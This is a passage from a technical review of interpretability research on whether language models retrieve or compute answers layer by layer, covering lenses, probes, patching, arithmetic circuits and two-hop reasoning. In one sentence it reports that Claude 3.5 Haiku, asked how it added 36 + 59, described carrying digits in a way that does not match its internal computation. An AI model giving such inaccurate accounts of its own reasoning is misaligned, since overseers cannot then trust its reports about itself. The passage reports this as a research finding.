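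Haviv and colleagues found similar phases for 786 facts that GPT-2 Medium completed correctly, except that the average probability of the chosen token fell from 62% to 21% in the last two layers. They attribute the drop to questions with several acceptable answers, and the top five tokens included more than one acceptable answer in 82 of the 100 cases they checked. A recalled answer can therefore lose most of its probability in the final layers, which is hard to reconcile with the description "early and stable".

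Other methods connect memorised text with the early layers. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked how training changes affect memorised passages. It found that these passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, and that MLP blocks had the largest effect. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* added random noise at the first layer and measured how far later layers brought the internal state back to normal. The recovery was weaker for memorised passages than for others, which suggests that exact recitation depends on more fragile details.

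*Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes an unresolved disagreement about which layers are involved in verbatim memorisation. Some studies link it to early layers, but another reduced it by switching off attention in the highest layers. Both could be right if early layers store the passage and late attention helps to reproduce it, much as late attention delivers facts about a subject.

### Copying from the prompt

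A copied word can become the top prediction late, even though copying ought to be the easiest kind of retrieval because the answer is already in the text. In one example from *interpreting GPT*, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs once, and the prompt then repeats its first three words. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" again, but the word ranks low until it reaches the top in the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the token stays unusually readable through the layers. As with stored facts, the information is present in early layers at one position but appears in the prediction at another position only in late layers.

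In a separate test on repeating text, the logit lens showed signs of the pattern only in the upper half of GPT-2's layers, even after several repetitions.

In the experiments by Merullo and colleagues, copied answers appeared in earlier layers than recalled ones. "Warsaw" became the top prediction at layer 16 when the prompt contained it and at layer 19 when the model had to recall it, and only recall went through a "Poland" stage first. This three-layer difference is small, and removing MLP blocks gave a much clearer separation. In one task, the model had to name an object's colour either exactly as it appeared in the prompt ("brown") or with a capital letter ("Brown"). Removing 24 MLP blocks from the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM reduced accuracy by 17% when the model could copy the word and by 73%, to almost nothing, when it had to capitalise it. Copying relies mainly on attention, while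 producing a word that isn't in the prompt also requires MLP blocks.

More recent models show no early difference either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) used the logit lens to compare memorised answers with answers taken from the prompt in several model families. The two became clearly distinguishable only in the second half of the network. Before that, the lens gives little indication of which source the model will use.

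### Wrong examples and late copying

Late copying can also replace a better answer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, followed by a new case. They made the labels consistently wrong in some prompts and used the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer over 14 datasets.

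Accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the examples were correct or wrong. At a certain depth, it began to decline with wrong examples but kept improving with correct ones. For GPT-J, this split occurred between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Skipping all layers after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy with wrong examples from 37% to 48% and lowered it with correct examples by less than two points. Skipping only the late attention layers had almost the same effect as skipping the late layers entirely, while skipping only the late MLP blocks had almost no effect.

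Halawi and colleagues traced part of the decline to individual attention heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the new case and raise the probability of those labels. If the prompt labels "tomato" and "garlic" as sports, such a head pushes the model to label "beet" as a sport too. The researchers used a single artificial dataset to pick five of these heads, about 1% of the heads in GPT-J. Removing them narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect labels by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads had little effect.

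In these cases, the order is the reverse of the one the timing test is based on. The early answer comes from processing the new case, and the late answer is partly a copy. Someone who took the late switch for the result of further reasoning would think it corrected the answer, when it introduced an error from the prompt.

The wrong examples account for only part of the late decline in accuracy. GPT-2 XL did slightly better without its late attention layers on some tasks even when the examples were correct. The five heads account for less than half of the gap, and setting a head's output to zero can disturb the model in other ways. The experiments cover only text classification, with many examples that are wrong in a consistent way.

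### Factual knowledge in the late layers

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, built a practical method on the idea that factual knowledge enters predictions late. Asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may find "Seattle" plausible at every layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", grows towards the end. DoLa favours tokens that have gained the most. It compares the final layer's probability for a token x with that of an earlier layer ℓ:

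$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \log\frac{p_L(x)}{p_\ell(x)}$$

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" rises from 40% at an earlier layer to 45% at the final layer, while that of "Olympia" rises from 5% to 40%. Ordinary decoding would choose "Seattle", but DoLa chooses "Olympia" because its probability grew by a factor of 8, compared with about 1.1 for "Seattle". DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability, so that it doesn't reward tokens that went from extremely unlikely to very unlikely. For the earlier layer, it uses the candidate layer whose distribution differs most from the final one.

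Chuang and colleagues based the method on trajectories in the 32-layer LLaMA-7B. When the model answered a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, its distribution was still changing in the last few layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986". It hardly changed after the middle layers for function words and for words copied from the question, such as "Nobel Prize". The copied word in the "plasma" example settled later, so copying has no fixed timing either. "Nobel Prize" may settle sooner because it is likely even without copying, whereas "plasma" was unusual in its context.

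DoLa brought large gains for the first LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues repeated the test on ten models from seven families in *Steering off Course* (2025). The share of questions on which the model preferred the single correct answer rose from 26% to 32% for LLaMA-7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. It stayed the same or fell for the other eight models, including Qwen 2 72B, where it fell from 44% to 39%. Tuning DoLa's settings did not change this pattern.

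Da Silva and colleagues also found that the original evaluation wrongly treated DoLa's scores as log-probabilities without normalising them. On a measure that allows several correct answers, the published result for LLaMA-7B was 64%. With correct scoring it was 52%, still well above the 41% without DoLa.

They explain the failures using the trajectories. On TruthfulQA, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low, then began to rise sharply at the same layer. If the probabilities of "Seattle" and "Olympia" rise together, comparing the final layer with an earlier one gives little reason to prefer either answer. Since both true and false answers rise late, a late rise doesn't show that factual knowledge has just entered. Names and dates may still settle late in LLaMA-7B, but the work on GPT-2 and GPT-J suggests a different reason: early layers can gather the facts at the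 subject's position long before attention moves one of them to the end of the prompt.

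## How arithmetic appears across layers

A late answer alone is poor evidence of computation, because recalled facts can also appear late. The timing test also checks for readable intermediate values before the answer. Arithmetic is a good way to evaluate that check, because researchers can work out in advance which values to look for.

### 21, then 42, then 49

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the clearest positive case. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completes with 49, and applied the Jacobian lens at the last token. Layer numbers are again percentages of the model's depth.

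| Layers | Readout |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 33 | None of the three numbers |
| About 33 to 71 | 21, 42 and 49 rise through the ranking together |
| Around 71 | 21 reaches first place |
| About eight layers later | 42 reaches first place |
| Final layers | 49 reaches first place |

The timing test predicts this trajectory for a computed answer. Activation patching gave the same order, with each value affecting the output at about the depth where the lens showed it, so the order is unlikely to be an artefact of the lens.

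The steps are close together, though. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so a gap of eight percentage points spans only about two samples. The shared rise before layer 71 is also hard to interpret. The number 49 was already climbing before 21 reached first place, perhaps because the model was preparing to output some number. Tracking an unrelated number such as 35 would show how much of the climb is specific to this sum. The pattern also may not hold for every model, since the arithmetic test failed in the replication on Qwen3.6-27B.

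A second example rules out the alternative explanation that the lens only shows guesses at the next token. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven", and, in the last layers, the rest of the word. Neither number belonged in the sentence. In a larger set of such trials, the result of the expression almost never ranked first in the lens unless the prompt told the model to think about it.

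Interventions on numbers worked less well than one might expect from these readouts. When the researchers used the lens's directions to replace one concept with another, swaps between countries succeeded most often and swaps between number words did poorly. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small integers outside the representations that the lens finds, or represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens.

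### What probes find before the logit lens

In smaller models, researchers can compare a lens with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one chosen property, such as whether a sum involves a carry, from a layer's vectors. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used linear probes and the logit lens on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta that gets 97% of additions right for numbers of up to six digits. All the readouts came from the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 347 + 158 = ". Yan describes four stages:

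| Stage | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formula structure | Probe for the form of the expression: a + b, b + a or a + a | Nearly 100% by layer 14 on four-digit numbers, after training on two-digit ones |
| Core computation | Probes for carries and for the sum | Nearly 100% from about layer 19 |
| Numerical abstraction | Probes for each digit of a three-digit sum | High and stable after layer 28 |
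| Output | First layer at which the logit lens ranks the sum first | Layers 23 to 31 |

Yan applied the logit lens to 1,000 sums with three-digit answers. No correct answer was the top prediction before layer 23, and 45.4% first became the top prediction at layer 30, although a later passage of the paper puts the peak at layer 28. The probes could therefore identify a sum at least four layers earlier than the lens, and usually about ten.

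Part of the reason is that the two methods test different things. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, and the logit lens checks whether the vector favours the token "505" over everything else in the vocabulary. Suppose layer 19 encodes only that the answer ends in 5, and this raises the logits of all 100 such numbers equally. Then "505" could rank anywhere among them, but a probe that only has to distinguish the numbers 500 to 509 would be right every time. The lens can also miss a complete sum that is not yet in output coordinates. Yan likewise considers the logit lens informative mainly in later layers.

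This also casts doubt on the order of the second and third stages. A sum determines its digits, so it is odd that the sum is readable at layer 19 and its digits only after layer 28. The gap may come from differences in difficulty and data. Each set of sums covered just ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, with 400 examples of each value, while there were only 1,000 problems in total for the digits.

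Another weakness of the carry probes is that a linear probe can compute a carry itself. If the vector holds the units digits 7 and 8 as quantities, the probe only has to add them and check whether the total exceeds 9. The last digit of a sum is harder for a linear probe to compute, because it drops from 9 to 0 when the total reaches 10. So the sum probes are better evidence that the model has done the addition, unless the vector holds the size of each number very precisely.

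Yan takes the four stages as evidence that the model computes answers rather than recalling memorised ones, but says that this evidence is correlational. Being able to read the carries from the model doesn't show that it uses them or how it adds.

### Three accounts of 36 + 59

Three lines of research from 2024 and 2025 give different explanations of how language models add numbers internally. The sum 36 + 59 = 95 illustrates the differences.

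Nikankin and colleagues explain how models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied individual neurons, the units inside an MLP block. Each neuron becomes active on certain inputs and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is. For 36 + 59, one neuron might promote all answers from 90 to 99, another all answers ending in 5, and a third all odd answers. If each adds 1 to the logits it promotes, 95 gets 3, while 85 and 91 get only 2. The answer 95 wins because it satisfies all three rules, even though no single neuron computes the sum.

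Nikankin and colleagues found many real neurons of this kind. One in Llama-3-8B is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and promotes those numbers, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of these matched at least one simple rule. Disabling all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Other rules still favoured the right answer, which is partly why accuracy didn't fall to zero.

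The model's mistakes are also consistent with this account. Problems it got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer less total support. There is no reason to expect a model that used the school method of adding and carrying to fail in this way.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the numbers themselves as positions on several dials. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent a number a roughly as a combination of

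$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each period T can be pictured as a dial with T marks. The first term grows steadily with the number, so the dials and this term together form a kind of helix. Adding 36 and 59 then amounts to adding angles. On the dial with ten marks, the marks are 36 degrees apart. The number 36 ends in 6, so it sits at 216 degrees, and 59 ends in 9, so it sits at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which points to 5, the last digit of the sum. On the dial with 100 marks, the marks are 3.6 degrees apart, and the angles add up to 129.6 + 212.4 = 342 degrees, which points to 95.

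The marks on the large dial are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that the small dials exist to separate such neighbours. The post also describes the need for them as something of an open question, since the large dial seems sufficient by itself.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran problems such as 20 + 59 and replaced the internal state at "20" with the state for 36. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the new correct answer by an average of 8.3. Inserting only the helix approximation of the state raised it by 7.2, so the approximation keeps most of what the model uses. In GPT-J's 28 layers, attention moves the two numbers to the last token mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the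 helix of the sum, and MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

They could not find out how the MLP blocks build it. They suspect the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

but were unable to isolate that calculation in the model. Because the identity multiplies two varying quantities, a tuned lens could not add two numbers ahead of time if the model stored them only on dials.

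The third account comes from the attribution graphs that Anthropic published in 2025, which show how a model's internal components influence one another on a given prompt. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has two parallel paths. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other uses the lookup component for 6 and 9 to get the last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When prompted to explain how it got the answer, the model generated a description of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which doesn't match the graph.

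The lookup component for 6 and 9, which supplies a memorised digit sum, is also active in text without a plus sign. In a list of academic references, the model reused it as part of a longer calculation to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. When the researchers replaced it with the component for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

These explanations are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a simple rule, and its response also repeats with a period of ten, like a dial. The explanations differ more on how the model combines the two numbers, and the answer may vary between models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix of the sum had less influence in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they suggest the dials may be one of several methods working together. Gemma-2-9B reads numbers one digit at a time, so it must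 also need a method for combining the digits.

On any of these accounts, labelling the answer 95 as either retrieval or computation alone would be misleading. Claude 3.5 Haiku retrieves the final 5 from a memorised table of digit sums, estimates the rough size, and combines the two, so retrieval is part of the computation.

The graphs also suggest why a lens can show intermediate values. On "(4 + 5) * 3", the components for 4 + 5 in Claude 3.5 Haiku push by default towards outputting "9". When the context requires another step, the same components also feed the multiplication. An intermediate value that starts as a possible output is easier for a lens to read than one with no connection to a token.

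### Six months after August

Calendar questions show the same mixture of retrieval and computation more plainly. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The first and last steps look like retrieval. The middle step is computation, and its result, 14, appears in neither the question nor the answer. The model uses ordinary addition even though researchers already knew that language models represent the months in a circle, so it could have moved six places round the circle instead.

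The evidence for the 14 comes from activation patching. Feucht and colleagues trained a search procedure to find the small part of the residual stream that carries the result of each task. They then copied the contents of that part from a question about months into an unrelated addition prompt. In more than 60% of cases, the model gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. They had trained the search on each task separately, so it could not have learned this conversion from months to numbers.

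The patched model produced different numbers for questions that had the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March. On the months questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patch still produced the right sum (here 30) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

Feucht and colleagues located the addition in the MLP block at layer 18, where 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block, add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons fall into groups, each of which computes the sum modulo a particular number, such as 2, 5 or 10, as a position on a dial of that size. This connects the neurons of the heuristics account with the dials of the trigonometric one. But the researchers had to strengthen the signal tenfold to change the model's answers by turning the dials, which suggests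 that other information also contributes.

Locating the addition at layer 18 helps explain Yan's results. In the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct, probes could decode sums almost perfectly from layer 19, but the sums first became the logit lens's top prediction between layers 23 and 31. If both models add at about the same depth, most of the layers in between translate the sum into an output token. A researcher who used only the logit lens would then place the addition 5 to 13 layers too late.

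### Correct sums behind memorised answers

Retrieval can also produce a trajectory that looks like computation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit additions and made 5% of the training answers wrong. Every digit in a wrong answer differed from the correct digit, so the model could reproduce the answer only by memorising it. The four-layer model learned almost all the wrong answers and still added new pairs of numbers almost perfectly.

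The model learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct sums even for problems whose training answers were wrong. It began replacing these sums with the memorised answers only after step 5,000.

A similar sequence remained across its layers. Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the first digit of the answer on the memorised problems:

| Layer | Correct digit ranked first | Memorised digit ranked first |
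|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 50% | About 10% |
| 3 | About 0% | About 100% |

The model therefore often has the correct digit one layer before it outputs the memorised one. The timing test would wrongly classify the memorised answer as computed because it appears later.

The 50% at layer 2 may reflect unfinished sums. For 3,536 + 4,028, adding the thousands digits gives 7, which is correct because the hundreds don't carry. With the random numbers in this experiment, the hundreds carry about half the time, so a model that had added the thousands digits but not yet allowed for the carry would be right about 50% of the time.

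The model seems to memorise answers by slightly modifying how it adds. It was trained to answer 3,536 + 4,028 with 6,108 instead of 7,564. Before memorising this, the model had a neuron that was active for sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. Afterwards, the neuron kept roughly the same pattern, but its activity on this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call such exceptions outlier heuristics. When they restored the MLP activity from before memorisation, the model lost most of its memorised answers but still added correctly.

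Even when the correct sum is readable, the memorised answer may not depend on it. Du and colleagues tested for such dependence using questions like "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", where the intermediate value is the mentor's name. Some training answers were again wrong. Removing the readable traces of the mentor's name made the memorised wrong answers substantially less likely, though it had a larger effect on correctly reasoned answers. The model was therefore using the name to retrieve answers that did not logically require it. Both models were small and trained from scratch, so large models may store exceptions differently.

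### Steps below the top token

Some models do useful work while writing only dots before their answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The model learned the task when it could write a row of dots before answering, and failed without them. To check that the dots mattered, the researchers froze the trained model and retrained only its final attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, which suggests that their positions held results the model needed.

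*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) applied the logit lens to a model of the same size. At layers 1 and 2, the top tokens were mostly numbers from the problem and from the steps of a solution. The dot began to replace them at layer 3. In the last layer, the dot dominated and the token for a solution step often came second, so a trajectory that recorded only the top token would have missed the solution step there.

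Bharadwaj then changed the program to pick the second-ranked token whenever the dot ranked first. With this change, the model wrote out readable solution steps. Bharadwaj concludes that the model calculates in the early layers and then overwrites the results with dots.

A simpler explanation for the second-ranked tokens is that the model learned two formats, since half of the training examples contained written solutions and half contained dots. It may rank the next word of a written solution second simply because the text could also continue that way. The changed decoding procedure also feeds each chosen token back into the model, which can then use the written steps. The recovered text may therefore be an ordinary chain of thought, not a record of what the model would have done at the dots.

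The paper's description of the task makes this more likely. Each written step depends on the result of an earlier one, and Bharadwaj says this kind of dependence doesn't suit dots, which the model processes in parallel. The experiment does not test whether changing the second-ranked number at one dot changes the final answer. Such a test would help decide between the two explanations.

### Huginn and the choice of block

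Huginn-3.5B runs the same four blocks of layers repeatedly before it outputs a token, which should give it room for hidden steps. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps while the model worked on problems like (9 + 8) × 2, with instructions to give only the answer. Each prediction passed through two initial blocks, 16 loops of the four repeated blocks, and two final blocks, for a total of 68. They decoded the blocks' outputs with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which applies the model's two final blocks before the unembedding matrix.

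The readout depended heavily on the combination of lens and block. After the fourth block of a loop, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits from the same vector. After the first block, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". As a result, the average rank of the model's final answer rose and fell once per loop, but these swings came from the lens and are not evidence that the model's prediction was changing.

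Lu and colleagues then restricted each lens to a block where it worked well. They chose 67 problems that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, a step-by-step calculation should bring up 6 first and then 7. Instead, both results rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer ahead. Around the sixth loop, the intermediate result overtook it in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer then, but they don't test this or rule out hidden steps.

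They compared 6 and 7 with the word "the", which makes the early rise hard to interpret, because all ten digits may rise once the model has classified the answer as a number. Comparing 6 and 7 with a digit that plays no part in the problem would have shown whether either rise was specific to the calculation.

Huginn may also be too weak at arithmetic to be a good test, because a model that rarely solves problems without written steps may have few hidden steps for any lens to find. It answered 19% of the full set of problems correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored below 5% without written steps, whether it ran 4 loops or 256. With written steps and 64 loops, it scored 25% under strict marking.

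## Questions that need two facts

In an arithmetic problem, a number that rises through the layers may only show that the model is about to output some number. Questions that combine two facts avoid this ambiguity. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can look up the animal and then its number of legs. Researchers call each lookup a hop. The bridge entity, "spider", is in neither the question nor the answer. If a lens shows "spider", the model has produced it internally, since preparing to output a number can't explain why a word for an animal appears.

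The model could also answer directly, without involving "spider". Texts about web-spinning animals often mention eight legs, so training may have linked the question's words to "8". Both routes rely on stored facts and give the same answer, but only the chain of two lookups forms an intermediate value and uses it. Two-fact questions are therefore the best test of whether a prediction trajectory can distinguish a stored answer from one the model worked out.

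A single answer can draw on both routes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, treat its probability as a sum over routes. For two hops, leaving out minor routes, the sum is

$$P(\text{answer}) \approx w_{\text{chain}}\,P(\text{bridge}\mid\text{clue})\,P(\text{answer}\mid\text{bridge}) + w_{\text{direct}}\,P(\text{answer}\mid\text{direct})$$

Suppose that both weights are 0.5, each hop succeeds with probability 0.9, and the direct link gives "8" with probability 0.6. The total probability of "8" is then 0.405 + 0.3, or about 71%. Removing the bridge leaves 30%, which may be enough to keep "8" the most likely answer. A model that uses the chain can therefore still answer correctly without the bridge. Replacing the bridge with another entity is a better test, because a model that uses the chain should then give a specific new answer.

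### From spider to ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this test on the spider question. The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in Claude's middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model without changing the prompt, the top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The replacement exchanges two coordinates. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant". For each vector h, the researchers calculate how much of each direction it contains, exchange the two amounts, and write the result back:

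$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which accounts for overlap between the two directions, and σ swaps the two entries of c. A vector with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of the vector at right angles to both directions stays the same. The researchers made this swap at every token position.

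They then ran the test on 50 two-fact prompts, picking each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge. A swap succeeded if the model's top prediction became the answer that fitted the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Guessing would be very unlikely to produce these rates, since each swap had to produce one particular new answer.

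The failures are harder to interpret. The model may have used a direct link, the swap may have been too weak, or the lens's direction may have poorly matched the model's own representation. The researchers also first confirm that the lens shows the bridge, so the success rate may be lower on questions where the bridge is hard to read.

The direction for "ant" might itself contain some "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer without the model looking anything up. The swap should then work at the same depths as one that replaces "8" with "6" directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying both kinds of swap to different ranges of layers. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect earlier than the answer swap by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth, or about four of the 25 layers they sampled. This gap is clearer than the one between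 21 and 42 in the arithmetic example, and it suggests that the model uses the bridge before it has the answer. A smaller part of the bridge swap's effect could still come from the answer, particularly in other models, since answer swaps always had the larger effect in the replication on Qwen3.6-27B.

### The readable part of a bridge

A lens direction may capture only some of what the model represents about a spider. To find out how much the rest matters, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each bridge without the lens. For China, they averaged the model's internal state over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it. They then subtracted the average over all bridges.

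They split each of these representations into two parts. The readable part was the best approximation they could build from 25 of the lens's token directions, and it accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance. The remainder was everything else. On 90 two-fact prompts, they swapped bridges using each part separately:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to fit the new bridge |
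|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 60% |
| Readable part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the readable part held at its original values | 6% |

The small readable part therefore had more than twice the effect of the much larger remainder. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to rebuild the readable part. Their last condition supports this, but holding the readable part at its original values does more than block the rebuilding. It also keeps that part indicating "China" while the remainder indicates another country. The fall to 6% shows that the readable part outweighs the remainder when the two conflict, which is slightly different from showing that the remainder does little when they agree.

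### Keeping shortcuts out

Earlier research found weaker evidence for the second hop. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They tested whether the model's internal recall of Wonder's name was stronger when the prompt described him indirectly than when it described someone else. They tested separately whether the model used its knowledge of Wonder, and took the two results together as a sign of the full chain.

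Yang and colleagues found substantial evidence for the first hop across 45,595 prompts covering 52 combinations of facts. In at most 23% of the combinations, evidence for the whole chain appeared in more than 80% of cases. They warned that the chain they detected might not be the main source of the answer. A model could retrieve "Stevie Wonder" and still get the mother's name mostly through a direct link.

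In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), several of the same researchers excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, along with questions a model could answer by guessing or from a partial match. The best models still combined facts in 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year, so success with one kind of bridge is weak evidence of success with another. The filter is imperfect because researchers can only estimate which names appeared together in undisclosed training data.

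Invented facts solve that problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) discusses models that learn from separate training examples that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. No text links Russ to Showing, so a correct answer about the birthplace of Russ's spouse requires both facts. Models often failed such questions unless they could write out the steps. But invented facts may make the test too hard, because models seem to combine facts from their original training more easily than facts added by fine-tuning.

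### Bridges that come too late or in the wrong form

Models often fail questions that combine two facts they can recall separately, even when the facts are real. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B could answer each half of 1,029 two-fact questions separately but failed 420 (41%) of the combined questions. For GPT-J, the share was 56%.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues proposed in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) that models can fail these questions because they find the bridge too late. If a model finds the bridge only at layer 20, for example, and the next fact is stored in layers 10 to 15, it has already passed the layers it needs. To test this idea, they copied internal states from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model another chance to process the bridge. This back-patching improved performance on such questions. However, Liu and colleagues suggest that the copied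 state may strengthen early recall of the answer itself, so the improvement doesn't prove that a late bridge was the problem.

Another possible cause is how the model represents the bridge. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* points out that a chain uses "Hay" twice, first as the output of the lookup about Russ and then as the input to the lookup about a birthplace. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" only teaches the model to output "Hay", and the resulting vector may not work as an input.

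*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) supports this account. The researchers changed facts in several models, such as a person's country of citizenship, and asked questions that depended on the new fact. When they made the change with fine-tuning or a related editing method, 25% to 56% of the wrong answers were the bridge itself, for example "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state.

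They then replaced the edited model's representation of the bridge with the unmodified model's representation of the correct bridge, taken from a neutral sentence (in this example, "This is about Japan"). On 213 difficult questions, this raised the accuracy of the edited Qwen2.5 models from 21–28% to about 55%. When they inserted the old bridge or an unrelated entity instead, accuracy never exceeded 20%. A lens could easily show "Japan" in a model that is about to output it, even though the model might be unable to use it for the second lookup.

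### When the answer appears first

If a model looks up the bridge and then the answer, the bridge should become readable first. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports this order in a small trained model. By layer 5, the logit lens gives the bridge a high probability at the token for the first relation. The answer's probability then rises in later layers, at the token for the second relation.

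*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) also found that the bridge came before the answer, in puzzles that never state the relation. After pairs such as "Lausanne, Bern", the model has to complete "Oshawa" with "Ottawa", the capital of the country that Oshawa is in. The model first formed a representation of Canada, mostly through a small number of attention heads.

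Liu and colleagues found many exceptions. They used questions with two to four hops from the MQuAKE dataset and decoded the model's internal states with Patchscopes. This method copies a state into a placeholder at the end of another prompt, after example descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and the model then describes what the placeholder represents. They recorded the first layer at which the description mentioned each entity. They looked for the bridge at the last token of the question's subject and for the answer at the last token of the question.

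For two-hop questions in Llama-3-8B, the bridge appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. For four-hop questions, the order reversed, with the first bridge at layer 5.6 and the answer at layer 4.2. Counting individual questions showed that reversals were common even with two hops:

| Hops | Questions with both entities readable | Answer readable before the first bridge |
|---|---|---|
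| 2 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% |

The averages for two-hop questions therefore combine cases with different orders. Liu and colleagues conclude that the end of a question can trigger direct recall of the answer while the chain is still in progress. They also cite earlier work in which models answered some multi-hop questions correctly after losing the knowledge needed for the first hop.

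Their own interventions suggest that direct recall matters more in some models than in others. They replaced individual internal states with states from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens lowered the answer's probability more than replacing states at the subject. In the stronger Llama-3-8B, the subject mattered much more.

The reversals are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Early-layer vectors often produce nearly random descriptions, and a common country or city may appear in one by chance. Recording the first layer with a match makes these chance matches more likely to count. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of descriptions most similar to the questions, the average gap for four-hop questions in Llama-3-8B shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. Subtracting the rate at which an unrelated bridge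 is readable, as Ni and Zou did, would help show how many early matches are accidental.

Patchscopes can also work out part of the answer itself, because the copied vector passes through the model's remaining layers as the model writes the description. If the vector represents only Texas, the description could still mention Austin, and the answer would count as readable before the model had reached it when answering the original question. Other flexible decoders have the same problem.

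Even a genuine reversal would not show that the model used a direct link. The bridge could be a word that the lens reads poorly, while the answer is a common name that it reads well. The model could also have guessed the answer early from the type of word required, as it may have done when the tuned lens showed "red" without first showing "Mars". After such a guess, the chain may still produce the final answer or make it more certain.

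### Where the model uses the bridge

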